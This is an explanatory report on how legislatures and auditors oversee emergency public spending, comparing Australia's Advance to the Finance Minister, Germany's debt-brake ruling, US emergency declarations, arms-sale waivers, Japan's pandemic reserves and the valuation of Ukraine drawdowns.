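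In 2017 the finance minister, Mathias Cormann, used the Advance to pay for a vote on same-sex marriage. The government had promised a compulsory national vote, but the Senate rejected the bill for it in November 2016. The budget of 9 May 2017 still mentioned A$170 million for such a vote, which the government would spend once Parliament passed the law. On 7 August the Cabinet decided that if the Senate refused again, the Australian Bureau of Statistics would run a voluntary postal survey, with results by 15 November. The Senate refused on 9 August, and Cormann allocated A$122 million to the bureau the same day.

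Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of Parliament, and several other people and groups sued. In *Wilkie v The Commonwealth* (2017), all seven judges of the High Court of Australia upheld the allocation and read each condition in the minister's favour. They held that a "need" is spending that ought to occur, for legal, practical or other reasons. It does not have to be critical, and it can come from the government's own decision. Spending is urgent if it cannot wait for the next regular appropriation bill, which usually reaches Parliament between October and February. The minister does not have to consider whether the government could introduce a special bill sooner. Finance officials' guidelines had once described an urgent need as one the government had to meet within two weeks, but the judges held that these did not bind the minister.

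To decide whether the payment was "unforeseen", the judges asked whether the government had actually foreseen it by 5 May, the last practicable day to add it to the bill. The government had foreseen a national vote on same-sex marriage and estimated its cost, but it had not foreseen a postal survey run by the national statistics agency, so the payment counted as unforeseen. A Senate committee had considered and rejected the stricter word "unforeseeable" in 1979.

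On this reading, a government can make spending urgent by setting itself a deadline. According to Inside Story, Stephen Donaghue, the Solicitor-General, argued in court that a Cabinet decision on timing could create the kind of urgency the act requires. The British Treasury's manual rules out much the same argument for advances from the Contingencies Fund, and its rule seems the better one for an overseer to apply, even where a court would not.

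Whether spending was unforeseen also depends on how narrowly officials describe it. The Bureau of Statistics' postal survey on same-sex marriage was new in August 2017, but the budget papers already included a national vote on the issue. An overseer should also check whether earlier budgets mention the spending under a broader description.

The challengers also argued that Parliament could not let a minister increase the budget by decree. The judges answered that the minister had not increased it, because Parliament had appropriated the whole A$295 million when the act came into force and he had only allocated part of it. The constitutional scholar Anne Twomey (2017), in *Wilkie v Commonwealth*, objected that the ruling lets the executive spend money under a standing authority without parliamentary scrutiny and even against Parliament's will. Her description is fair, given that the Senate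 had twice rejected the bill for a national vote. Parliament also cannot disallow an allocation afterwards, as the Parliament of Australia's *Wilkie v Commonwealth and Parliamentary Control of Appropriations* notes. But however urgent Cormann thought a need was, he could not allocate more than the A$295 million cap without asking Parliament to appropriate more.

### Linked and limited in time: Germany's €60 billion

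Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, limits new federal borrowing under a rule known as the debt brake. A majority of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can lift the limit for a natural disaster or an "unusual emergency situation". The situation must be beyond the government's control and substantially harm public finances, and members must adopt a repayment plan. The legislature declares the emergency, but a court can still review whether the declaration was justified.

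The Bundestag first declared an emergency over Covid-19 in March 2020. It authorised about €180 billion of borrowing for 2021 and then added €60 billion, which the government did not need. In January 2022 the Bundestag voted to move that €60 billion into the Energy and Climate Fund, so that ministries could use it in later years for energy-efficient buildings, low-carbon transport and new industrial plants. The change applied retroactively to the 2021 budget, so the borrowing would count against a year in which the constitutional borrowing limit was already lifted. A group of 197 opposition members asked the Federal Constitutional Court to strike the act down.

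Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared the Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 void on 15 November 2023. Its press summary, *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023), gives three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

The judges accepted that the pandemic was an emergency, but one ground for their ruling was that lawmakers had not shown that climate programmes would help to overcome it. The government argued that the pandemic had weakened the economy and that reliable public money for climate and digital projects would encourage private investment and speed the recovery. The judges did not call this impossible, but the explanatory memorandum did not cover what the fund had done with an earlier pandemic transfer or why the €60 billion had gone unused. The fund dated from 2010, and its programmes were older than the crisis.

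Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023), judges review whether lawmakers' account of the link between the emergency and the borrowing is "plausible and tenable", not whether the borrowing was necessary or proportionate. Lawmakers have less leeway as the triggering event recedes, because they have had more time to think, and each further round of emergency borrowing requires more detailed reasons. By January 2022 the pandemic was almost two years old. The judges also ruled out emergency borrowing for general policies that lawmakers pursue only because the suspended borrowing limit gives them the opportunity.

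The other two grounds concerned timing. First, a declaration of emergency covers one fiscal year, and the borrowing it allows must pay for measures in that year. If the emergency continues, the Bundestag must decide again. Second, lawmakers had passed the act after the end of the year whose budget it changed.

The fund lost €60 billion, and lawmakers had to find other money for any commitments it could no longer meet. In *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*, Waldhoff calls the decision the court's first authoritative interpretation of the 2009 debt brake. The decision is strict about dates and reasons but fairly relaxed about amounts. The judges noted that the Bundestag could borrow again in a later year if the conditions for an emergency were met again.

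The time test is the easiest for an overseer to apply because it requires only the date the emergency authority expired and the date officials signed the contract.

### The National Emergencies Act

In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define a national emergency or set any test for declaring one. The president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress and names the statutes whose powers he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, which he can do indefinitely. Every six months the executive must report the spending attributable to the emergency, and each house of Congress is supposed to meet to consider a vote on ending it.

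The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a vote by the House alone to reverse the Attorney General's decision to let a foreign student stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Concurrent resolutions don't go to the president, so in 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

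A president who has declared an emergency will normally veto a resolution to end it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Thirty-four senators can therefore keep an emergency in force even if everyone else in Congress wants to end it.

### The border wall, 2019 to 2021

The government partly shut down for 35 days in the winter of 2018–19 because President Trump wanted $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border. Congress then approved $1.375 billion for border fencing. On 15 February 2019, Trump signed that law and declared a national emergency at the border. He planned to add about $6.7 billion from other sources, but only one of them, $3.6 billion in military construction money, required the declaration.

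That money came under section 2808 of title 10 of the US Code. When a national emergency "requires use of the armed forces", the section lets the Defense Secretary spend construction money not yet obligated on military construction necessary to support that use. On 3 September 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper approved 11 wall projects and postponed 127 construction projects that Congress had funded at bases in the United States and abroad.

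The declaration would have had difficulty meeting the Australian or German conditions. The wall was hardly unforeseen, since Congress had spent the winter arguing about it and had approved a smaller sum. Nearly seven months passed between the declaration and Esper's decision, which does not suggest urgency. On the day he declared the emergency, Trump said that he did not need to do it but wanted to build the wall faster. The government argued that families were arriving in growing numbers, that detention space was short and that troops were already helping at the border. Those pressures were real, but the National Emergencies Act did not require Trump to show that they were new or that they could not wait.

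Congress voted twice to end the southern border emergency that President Trump declared in February 2019. The first resolution passed the House 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41. Trump vetoed it on 15 March 2019, and the House's vote to override, 248 to 181, fell 38 short of two-thirds. That autumn both houses passed a second resolution, Trump vetoed it too, and the Senate failed to override him. The emergency therefore continued until President Biden ended it on 20 January 2021, even though majorities in both houses had voted to end it in 2019.

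Opponents did better in court when they challenged the use of the money than when they challenged the emergency itself. In December 2019 a federal judge in California held that the wall projects did not meet the conditions of section 2808 because they were neither military construction nor necessary to support the armed forces. An appeals court agreed in October 2020, but the judge had suspended his order during the appeal, so the ruling did not stop the work. In a Texas case, a judge blocked the same money in December 2019, but an appeals court lifted the block within a month and later held that El Paso County lacked standing, meaning it had too little stake in the matter to sue. A judge in Washington held that whether there was an emergency at all was a political question that courts could not decide.

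The government transferred a further $2.5 billion to the wall under a provision limited to "unforeseen military requirements" for which Congress had not refused money. In June 2020 the federal appeals court in California held that the wall met neither condition. But the Supreme Court had let the spending go ahead in July 2019, because the government had made a sufficient showing that the challengers had no right to sue over that provision. The clearest American ruling on the word "unforeseen" therefore came too late to affect most of the money.

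### Arms sales without the wait

The emergency waiver for large arms sales comes from section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act. The president has delegated the waiver authority to the Secretary of State, who must certify that the national security interest requires an immediate sale and send Congress a detailed justification. Using the waiver does not itself spend US appropriations.

| Date | Buyers | Value |
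|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Jordan | $8.1 billion |
| 9 December 2023 | Israel | More than $106 million |
| 29 December 2023 | Israel | $147.5 million |
| 2025 | Israel | Nearly $3 billion |
| 6 March 2026 | Israel | More than $650 million |
| 19–20 March 2026 | The UAE, Kuwait, Jordan | More than $23 billion, including $6 billion that needed no notice to Congress |
| 1 May 2026 | Bahrain, Israel, Kuwait, Qatar, the UAE | $25.8 billion, of which the State Department announced $8.6 billion |

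Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used the waiver in 2019 after it became clear that the sales would have trouble in Congress, according to PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023). The Intercept (2019) quoted a Democratic congressional source who said the administration was clearing a backlog of more than 20 proposed sales, many of which the Senate would have blocked. If so, the urgency came partly from the risk of losing a vote. Both houses passed resolutions against some of the sales, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

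The State Department's inspector general reported in August 2020 that Pompeo's certification had met the requirements of the Act. That finding covers only the paperwork. The report did not decide whether there had been an emergency, because the Act does not define the word. It also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk that the weapons would kill civilians.

In December 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken used the waiver twice to approve sales to Israel for its war in Gaza. The first was for nearly 14,000 rounds of tank ammunition. The second included fuses, charges and primers that Israel needed to use artillery shells it had already bought. These were small purchases of items for immediate use, but they were controversial, since a much larger aid package was stalled in Congress at the time.

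The waivers of 2026 came after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February. The first covered more than 20,000 bombs for Israel. Two weeks later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared an emergency to sell weapons to three Arab states under Iranian attack. Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress* reported that Congress had been reviewing some of these packages and that the State Department had not formally submitted others. The reported total was $23 billion, but according to WDEF's *US approves $23 billion in arms sales to Arab allies*, $6 billion of that was commercial sales and changes to earlier packages, for which the law required no notice. The waiver therefore covered about $17 billion.

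In May, by contrast, the announced total was too low. Reuters' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* (2026) listed five sales that the State Department announced on May 1. Six days later, Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Approves $25.8 Billion in Weapons Push for Mideast Nations* (2026) put the true total at three times the announced amount.

The notices, in a copy of the Congressional Record at congress.wiki (2026), show that the five announced sales were new. The $17.2 billion missing from the press releases was for three additions to Patriot missile sales to Bahrain, Kuwait and the UAE, which Congress had first heard about in 2019 or 2020. An overseer who relied on the press releases would have missed the largest item, the Kuwaiti package, which rose from $800 million in 2020 to $10.1 billion.

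Rubio's determination also covers "any further amendments specific to the cost, quantity, or requirements of these cases". Those words appear to let the department enlarge the same sales later without declaring a new emergency. That seems to fit poorly with the idea of a limited time, and a committee should ask whether the department reads the words that way.

One of the May sales complicates the point about appropriations because Israel would pay for it with Foreign Military Financing, which is American aid that Congress appropriates. That sale is a $992.4 million purchase of guided rockets. The notices list the buyers' own national funds as the source of payment for all the other sales. The waiver did not provide the aid, but it removed the review of how Israel would spend it.

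### Whether the government made its own emergency

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has objected to the 2026 waivers in two statements published by the committee's Democrats. In the statement on the bombs for Israel, he said the administration had created the emergency itself. He argued that it had insisted it was fully prepared for the war, but that a rush for munitions suggested otherwise. In the statement on a waiver for more than $25 billion of arms, he said only one of the cases contained weapons ready for immediate export.

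The State Department explained why it saw an emergency in the memorandum that accompanied Rubio's determination of 1 May. It conceded that the United States and Israel launched the war, and said they did so because Iran was rebuilding its nuclear sites and missile stocks. It also said that Iran had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at the five buyer countries, killed people there and damaged Qatar's gas plants, at an estimated cost of $20 billion a year in lost revenue. The Gulf states had used American-made Patriot systems to intercept many of the attacks. The department concluded that the danger was too immediate for a 30-day wait.

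The department has the better legal argument on who caused the emergency, because nothing in section 36 excludes an emergency that the government helped to create. It also has a reasonable moral argument, since the memorandum does not describe Bahrain or Kuwait as parties to the decision to attack, and refusing them interceptors would not have undone it.

Meeks's point about delivery is harder to answer. If a missile takes three years to build, a 30-day review lengthens the wait by less than 3%. The department could reply that signing earlier secures an earlier place in the production queue, which may be true when many countries want the same missile, but the memorandum gives no delivery dates to check this against. It also describes the Iranian strikes as "ongoing" and leaves out the ceasefire, which by then had held, though barely, for more than three weeks. The fragile ceasefire was a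 good reason to restock, but perhaps also a reason to allow the 30-day review.

The link to the emergency varies from item to item. Patriot interceptors and guided rockets replace what the buyers were firing at missiles and drones. Kuwait's $2.5 billion command system, which connects radars to launchers, would also help, but the package includes construction and planning for a second phase of the programme, which looks more like long-term modernisation.

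Elias Yousif of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, told Responsible Statecraft that a war is a necessary but not a sufficient reason to use the waiver. He asked whether there were more emergencies or whether the government was normalising an extraordinary power. Frequent use of the waiver affects Congress even in cases where the secretary does not use it. In September 2026 Meeks refused to clear a $2.8 billion sale of heavy bombs to Israel. Committees have long used such informal holds to bargain for changes. But ABC News' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026) reported that this one was unlikely to matter, since Rubio could bypass review once he had formally notified Congress.

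### Why courts can review some triggers

How far courts and auditors can judge whether spending was urgent depends largely on the statute's wording. In Australia in 1979, the Senate committee wanted a rule that ministers could use the Advance only in "urgent and unforeseen circumstances". Dennis Rose, a government lawyer, warned that auditors and courts could then decide whether each payment qualified, and that the government might have to recover money from people it had wrongly paid. He suggested requiring instead that the minister be "satisfied" that the spending was urgent and unforeseen, and the government adopted this rule. The High Court later quoted his advice. Judges can still check that the minister's view was reasonable and rested on a correct reading of the law. They did so in *Wilkie*, but did not decide whether Australia urgently needed a postal survey.

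German lawmakers moved in the opposite direction in 2009, when an amendment introduced narrower terms. Before then, the constitutional court checked only whether the legislature's account of an economic disturbance was plausible. The court now decides for itself whether there was a natural disaster or an unusual emergency beyond the government's control, and it excludes crises that were foreseeable for a long time or that the state caused. A German judge could therefore consider Meeks's first objection directly, whereas the text of section 36 gives an American judge no standard for assessing it.

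American statutes often combine terms that judges leave to the executive with terms that judges will interpret themselves. In the border wall cases, judges would not decide whether there was a "national emergency" at the border, but they were willing to decide whether a wall was "military construction" and "necessary to support" troops. Anyone challenging an emergency commitment in an American court should therefore look first at the conditions on the use of the money.

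A reviewer also needs a stated justification to examine. The German court struck down the €60 billion largely because lawmakers had to give reasons and gave inadequate ones. Section 36 requires a justification, so outsiders can compare Rubio's memorandum with the ceasefire. The National Emergencies Act requires the president to name the statutes he will use, but not to show why ordinary legislation would be too slow.

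Someone must also have the right to sue. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag can bring a case without showing any personal injury, and the 197 members who challenged the 2021 supplementary budget were more than a quarter of the 736 members. Australia's High Court left open whether Wilkie could sue as a member of Parliament, because his challenge failed on other grounds. In the United States, much of the litigation over the border wall was decided on who could sue.

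Timing also affects the quality of a minister's reasons. When Cormann allocated the A$122 million, he published an explanation saying that the spending was urgent "because it was unforeseen", which conflated two separate conditions. After the lawsuits began, he swore an affidavit that addressed each condition separately, and the High Court relied on it. A committee that asks for the minister's reasons on the day of the commitment will get a less polished account, and probably a more useful one.

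## Tracing the money and valuing what was handed over

An emergency commitment can meet every legal condition when an official signs it and still go wrong afterwards. The supplier may deliver half the goods, a city may return a grant it never used, or a department may misprice equipment it gives away. Auditors find these problems by following the commitment from one record to the next. In the United States, the last record is usually a report by the agency's inspector general, an independent auditor who works inside the agency and also reports to Congress.

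### The American records in order

| Record | What it shows | When it appears | Where the trail breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of funds by OMB | How much of an account the agency may use, and on what conditions | Within two business days, if OMB publishes it | It covers an account, not a purchase |
| Obligation in the agency's accounts | How much of the account the agency has committed | In quarterly reports | Totals only, and officials may have left a commitment out |
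| Contract or grant entry | Recipient, date and amount | Days to months after signing | Little detail below the first recipient |
| Payment | Cash leaving the Treasury | After delivery | Nothing appears if the government pays in goods or credits |
| Inspector general's audit | Whether the goods existed, arrived and cost what officials claimed | Often years later | It needs documents that officials may not have kept |

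Records of the hospital generator contract of 1 March would appear in stages. OMB's release would show how much of the preparedness account the department could use that quarter, without mentioning generators. The quarterly report would include the $90 million, but only as part of a total. The contract's entry in the federal database would be the first record to name the supplier. Officials normally have three business days to enter a new contract, but 30 days if they bought under the urgency exception to competitive bidding. The public website also holds back Defense Department contracts for 90 days, so the purchases an overseer most wants to see may be the last to appear.

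The contract entry lists the company that signed but gives outsiders much less information about its subcontractors. If the department had instead granted the $90 million to a state, the entry would list the state, and the hospitals that received the generators might appear only in the state's own records.

Payment records have a different weakness because they cover only cash. GAO's manual describes a few statutes that let the government buy land with "monetary credits". Instead of a cheque, the seller receives credits to set against money it owes the government in other dealings. The agency does not need an appropriation to cover the price. These credits are rare, but payment records also miss goods that a government hands over.

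An inspector general can check the goods themselves, but the check comes late. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Revaluation of the Support Provided to Ukraine* (2024) appeared nearly three years after the first of the weapons transfers it examined, and it tested a sample of them. A committee that wants a useful audit should ask at signing for the details hardest to reconstruct, which are the calculation behind the quantity, the serial numbers and the delivery dates.

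### Japan's pandemic reserves

Article 87 of Japan's constitution lets the Diet, the national parliament, create a reserve fund for needs not foreseen in the budget. The cabinet spends the money on its own responsibility and must get the Diet's approval afterwards. On the usual reading, a refusal embarrasses the cabinet but does not undo the payments. The Diet's vote is therefore closer to the US House's 1862 censure of Simon Cameron than to a British vote to repay the Contingencies Fund.

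Japan's ordinary reserve is about ¥500 billion a year. The cabinet used ¥307.7 billion of it in the financial year that began in April 2023, according to *予備費*, the chapter on the reserve in the Ministry of Finance's annual accounts.

In June 2020 the government asked the Diet for a pandemic reserve of ¥10 trillion, twenty times the usual size. Opposition members called it Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's "pocket money", according to *Japan's $ 94 billion reserve to combat pandemic sparks ire* (Reuters, 2020). Abe promised to report on the spending "as needed and at the appropriate time". *Japan details some spending in controversial US$ 92 billion budget reserves* (Kontan) gives the partial breakdown that Finance Minister Taro Aso had already provided when the government presented the request. He wanted at least ¥5 trillion in case later waves of infection turned severe, and another ¥5 trillion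 to respond swiftly to "any situation". The purpose of that second half was so broad that the Diet had little to check the spending against.

Journalists and auditors could trace how much of the wider pandemic budgets remained unspent. In June 2021 the Nikkei newspaper put the amount at about ¥30 trillion, roughly 40% of the additional budgets since the outbreak (Reuters, 2021). That November the Board of Audit, which examines the state's accounts, reported that ministries had budgeted ¥65 trillion for 770 projects over two financial years, spent ¥42 trillion and carried ¥21 trillion forward into the next year (Jiji Press, *税の無駄2108億円 コロナで件数減、20年度決算報告*, 2021).

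It was much harder to say what the reserve money had bought, because ministries mixed it with ordinary and supplementary budget money. One line in *令和４年度一般会計新型コロナウイルス感染症及び原油価格・物価高騰対策予備費の執行状況（令和４年度決算時点）*, the Japanese Cabinet Office's table of reserve spending in the 2022 financial year, shows a total budget of ¥8.85 trillion, of which ¥2.4 trillion came from the reserve. Officials had spent ¥3.80 trillion of the total by the end of the year.

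How much of the ¥2.4 trillion reserve had been used depends on the accounting convention, even though the payments are the same. If reserve money is counted as spent first, all of it had been used. If it is counted as spent last, none had, because the other ¥6.45 trillion covered all the spending. The Cabinet Office treated the reserve money as a separate stream and attributed ¥767.7 billion of the spending to it. The table lists four such conventions. The Cabinet Office published it in response to a September 2023 Board of Audit report on the reserves, more than three years after Abe's promise.

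Cabinet decisions are also a poor guide to how the money was finally used. In August 2021 the cabinet approved ¥841.5 billion from the reserve for the vaccination campaign and ¥237.3 billion for treating patients. Officials later moved ¥132.8 billion from vaccination to treatment, which increased the money for patients by 56%, according to a note in a table by Japan's Ministry of Finance, *令和3年度一般会計新型コロナウイルス感染症対策予備費の執行状況（令和３年度決算時点）*.

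Dates are often the most useful part of these tables. On 25 March 2022, six days before the financial year ended, the cabinet committed another ¥1.45 trillion. By the end of the year, officials had spent none of the ¥346 billion included for test kits, border quarantine and payments to low-income households. Something similar happened with a later reserve for rising prices. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *令和５年度一般会計原油価格・物価高騰対策及び賃上げ促進環境整備対応予備費の執行状況（令和５年度決算時点）* records that the cabinet released ¥1,131 billion on 22 December 2023 and that officials had spent ¥59 billion, about 5%, by the end of March. The Cabinet Office explained that planning had taken longer than expected, which is believable for payments to households because they take time to organise. But if officials could not spend the money for three months, the Diet probably had time to vote on it.

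"Spent" can also mean that the money has reached only an intermediary. By March 2022 the health ministry had paid ¥2,450 billion into a fund for vaccine purchases, but the fund's managers had passed ¥1,458 billion on to manufacturers, nearly ¥1 trillion less. Arab News reported that local governments returned unused ¥478.8 billion of the ¥3,446 billion for 16 large projects.

The vaccine figures come from Yoshida (2024), *令和４年度決算検査報告の概要*, a Board of Audit official's slides on the Board's annual report. The slides also cover the Board's best-known finding, about the 882 million doses the ministry arranged to buy, roughly seven for every person in Japan. The ministry's papers did not adequately explain how officials had arrived at that number, and the ministry could not explain it further to the auditors. It also had no record of its stock on any past date, because staff looked up deliveries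 and distributions when needed and never wrote down the difference. Of 120 million AstraZeneca doses on order, prefectures had received 185,900 by March 2022. The ministry cancelled 62 million and agreed a refund without checking whether the amount was right.

Without the calculation behind the figure of 882 million doses, the Board could not conclude that it was too high, and the ministry could not show that it was reasonable. An official under pressure may be right to guess high when nobody knows which vaccine will work, but writing down the basis for the guess takes little time. The Board asked the ministry to prepare and keep such a calculation in future, even for urgent purchases.

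Auditors learned the most when they checked what the money had paid for. The Board examined 496 of the 3,483 hospitals that received grants for keeping beds free for Covid-19 patients. One had claimed for 78 beds in August 2021 but had enough staff to take patients in only 41. Of the 63 gene-sequencing machines that prefectures had bought with pandemic grants, 21 had never been used for the official testing they were bought for. Payment records would not have revealed either problem, because the hospitals and laboratories had received the sums recorded.

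Some emergency spending may never be separated from ordinary spending in the accounts. Japan's July 2024 survey of its pandemic spending, *新型コロナウイルス感染症対策関連予算の執行状況等について* (Cabinet Office, 2024), covered only the 763 projects for which ministries had kept budgets and spending separate from their other work.

Governments can also redirect unspent money to a different purpose. In November 2024 Japan's government planned $8.3 billion of support for chips and AI in a supplementary budget, including $6.26 billion meant for small businesses during the pandemic. Data Center Dynamics, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that opposition members called using this money for the chipmaker Rapidus misappropriation, which Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba denied. The German government had tried something similar with its €60 billion, but the legal problem there was the emergency borrowing behind it.

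### Weapons from stock

Japan's auditors had payments to trace. When an American president sends weapons abroad from military stock, however, there is no new contract or payment for the weapons themselves. The services take the items from their inventories and usually pay for shipping with money they already have. The main figure limiting the president is the value officials assign to the items sent.

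This power, the Presidential Drawdown Authority, comes from section 506 of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Congress raised the usual $100 million annual cap to $11 billion for the 2022 fiscal year, $14.5 billion for 2023 and $7.8 billion for 2024. GAO's *Ukraine Assistance* (2024) reports that presidents authorised about $3 billion of drawdowns in the 60 years to July 2021, then almost $24 billion for Ukraine alone between August 2021 and March 2024, in packages about two weeks apart.

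Before the president signs a drawdown order, the military services estimate what the items are worth, and the order sets a maximum in dollars. After delivery, the services are supposed to replace the estimate with the actual value within 90 days. They enter both values by hand in a system run by the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon office that manages arms transfers. The agency had built the system for drawdowns of $100 million a year. The system did not record serial numbers or delivery dates, which are needed to work out the accounting value of a particular vehicle.

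In the inspector general's sample, the Army and the Air Force could supply serial numbers for only 369 of 521 items across five types of equipment. The Air Force had no serial numbers for its 39 Humvees. For one kind of armoured truck, the auditors asked for 307 numbers and the Army sent 508, because it could not tell which trucks had gone out under which order. At the end of September 2023, the Army still had on its books 96 items that it had already given away, out of 1,158 in its part of the sample.

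GAO estimated from a random sample of the unclassified records that officials could not support 61% of the values with documents. The margin of error gives a range of about 53% to 69%, so the true share is very likely more than half. In one record, the paperwork listed 179,900 items at $20.92 each, or $3.8 million, but officials had charged $107.9 million against the president's limit. One employee maintained the spreadsheet-like tracker of how much of the limit remained.

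### The $6.2 billion revaluation

Until 2023 the services usually valued the equipment at replacement cost, the price of buying a substitute today. On 31 March 2023 the Pentagon's finance office told them to value vehicles and other durable equipment at net book value instead, which is the original cost minus depreciation. If the Army buys a truck for $400,000 and expects to use it for 20 years, its book value is $200,000 after ten years and zero after twenty, even if it still runs. The Pentagon assumes no scrap or resale value at the end.

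Ammunition and missiles do not depreciate under this rule. The services value them at a moving average of what they paid. If they buy four rockets at $100 and four more at $200, each rocket counts as $150.

In May 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had overvalued aid to Ukraine by at least $3 billion. In June it raised the figure to $6.2 billion, with $2.6 billion for fiscal year 2022 and $3.6 billion for 2023. Because officials had charged too much against the caps for aid already announced, the Pentagon concluded that it could still give another $6.2 billion. That was about a quarter of the total Congress had allowed for Ukraine under the caps by then, and Congress did not vote on the amount again.

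Most of the change came from old vehicles. In the inspector general's list of the 37 orders before and after the revaluation, durable equipment fell from $5.9 billion to $1.6 billion (73%), while ammunition and other supplies fell by 18%. The total for all the orders fell from $20.75 billion to $13.63 billion, a difference of $7.1 billion rather than $6.2 billion. A committee should ask the Pentagon to reconcile the two figures.

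### Pricing 107 Bradleys

The clearest example in the audit is a batch of 107 Bradley Fighting Vehicles, armoured carriers that the Army had owned for years. The Army first priced them at replacement cost and then, after the March 2023 instruction, at the average book value of its whole fleet of that model. The auditors then used accounting records to work out the book value of those 107 vehicles.

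| Valuation | 107 Bradleys | Each | Bradleys that fit under a $100 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | $1,031.5 million | $9.64 million | 10 |
| Average book value of the fleet | $103.0 million | $0.96 million | 103 |
| Book value of these vehicles | $31.4 million | $0.29 million | 340 |

The last column divides $100 million, the ordinary annual cap, by the value of one vehicle. If Bradleys are valued at replacement cost, a president could send ten in a year before needing Congress to raise the cap. If the same vehicles are valued at their own book value, the same law would let him send 340, enough to equip several battalions.

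Revaluation can also be applied to equipment already sent. If the president has sent the 107 Bradleys and officials have charged $1,031.5 million against a larger cap, changing to the vehicles' own book value cuts the charge to $31.4 million and frees $1,000.1 million. At the new value, that would cover about 3,400 more Bradleys, if the Army had them to spare. The cap doesn't limit transfers of equipment with a book value of zero, because they add nothing to the charge. The auditors calculated that 98 of the 99 Stryker armoured vehicles in their sample would have reached a book value of zero by 30 September 2023.

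Replacement cost can also mislead. The Army no longer buys the M113, an armoured carrier, so it had used the $3.4 million price of the newer vehicle that replaces it. The average book value of an M113 was $71,220. Ukraine was getting M113s, so using the newer vehicle's price overstated the value of the aid.

The services also did not apply the new rule consistently. The Marine Corps raised its value for 96 howitzers from $91.2 million to $223.3 million, although their book value was $19 million. Every service had certified that its figures followed the rule. The inspector general found that the revised values in the sample were still $1.9 billion too high, and GAO learned that one part of the Pentagon had identified almost $2 billion in further reductions by April 2024. These two figures may overlap, so adding them together could count some of the same errors twice.

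### Choosing a price for the cap

The Act defines the value of this equipment as what the government paid for it, "adjusted as appropriate for condition and market value". The inspector general judged that the March 2023 rule complied with this definition. GAO thought the definition was too unclear to determine which valuation method to use, and added that the Act does not state the purpose of the cap. Pentagon officials told GAO that the appropriate value depends on that purpose. Replacement cost fits if Congress wants to limit the cost of restocking, but fair value, meaning what a buyer would pay, may be the right figure if Congress wants taxpayers to know what the government gave away.

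The inspector general is right that the wording favours the original cost over the price of a new model. But an adjustment for "condition and market value" hardly requires officials to treat a working armoured vehicle as worthless. Army officials evidently agreed, since they told auditors they did not want to value equipment at zero. Their valuations broke the accounting rule, but for a sensible reason. Other officials warned that valuing equipment at zero could in theory let the Pentagon send unlimited quantities, which they did not believe Congress had intended.

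Congress also set the $11 billion and $14.5 billion caps in May and December 2022, when the services were generally charging replacement cost. Any members who considered how much equipment the caps would cover would have assumed those prices. The new rule then let the same caps cover more equipment. Many members wanted to send Ukraine more and might have agreed to the change, but it didn't require their approval.

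The Pentagon's finance chief replied that the department had stayed within the law and that Ukraine could not and would not have received more equipment if the values had been right from the start. That may be true of past packages, since a service can run short of spare vehicles long before it reaches a cap, but the freed $6.2 billion remained available for later ones.

A monetary cap on in-kind transfers without a settled price, including computing time, is only as strict as the rule used to value them. The simplest protection is for the legislature to write the valuation rule into the law that sets the cap, so that officials cannot change the price halfway through. The legislature could also cap quantities, because a dollar limit doesn't account for how long replacements take. GAO has warned that the Pentagon may not be able to replace some of the equipment quickly.

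An overseer who cannot change the law can still ask for a list of items with quantities and serial numbers, and price it at both book value and replacement cost. Book value shows how much of the cap the executive has used under its own valuation rule. Replacement cost better indicates how much money the military will ask Congress for to refill its stocks. If the two figures are far apart, the committee should ask for the replacement estimate before the next package goes out.

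The fiscal year 2026 appropriations law requires officials to notify Congress of the value at acquisition cost in certain circumstances, but the requirement lasts only for that year and does not settle how to define value for the cap. As of September 2026, GAO still listed five of its seven recommendations to the Pentagon as open, including the one for a valuation rule specific to drawdowns.

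## Overseeing commitments that are kept secret

Congress could argue about the price of a Bradley because it knew the Army was sending Bradleys, but overseers have less to work with when the executive hides what the money is for. During the Second World War, the US War Department spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb, and almost none of the members of Congress who voted for the money knew its purpose. Between 2023 and 2025, the British government used a court order that nobody could lawfully mention to hide a resettlement scheme it expected to cost about £850 million.

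The atomic bomb project is the better documented of the two cases, because officials recorded what they told members of Congress and what they refused to tell them.

### Paying for the atomic bomb

The earliest uranium work cost so little that it went unnoticed. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) describes how a small committee on uranium drew its money from the Bureau of Standards, a federal science agency, without Congress's knowledge.

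On 9 October 1941, Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, described British findings on a uranium bomb to President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without further permission. He indicated that he could find a way to finance the project, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. A month later, a scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. In January 1942, Roosevelt returned the papers to Bush with a handwritten "OK" and advised Bush to keep them in his own safe.

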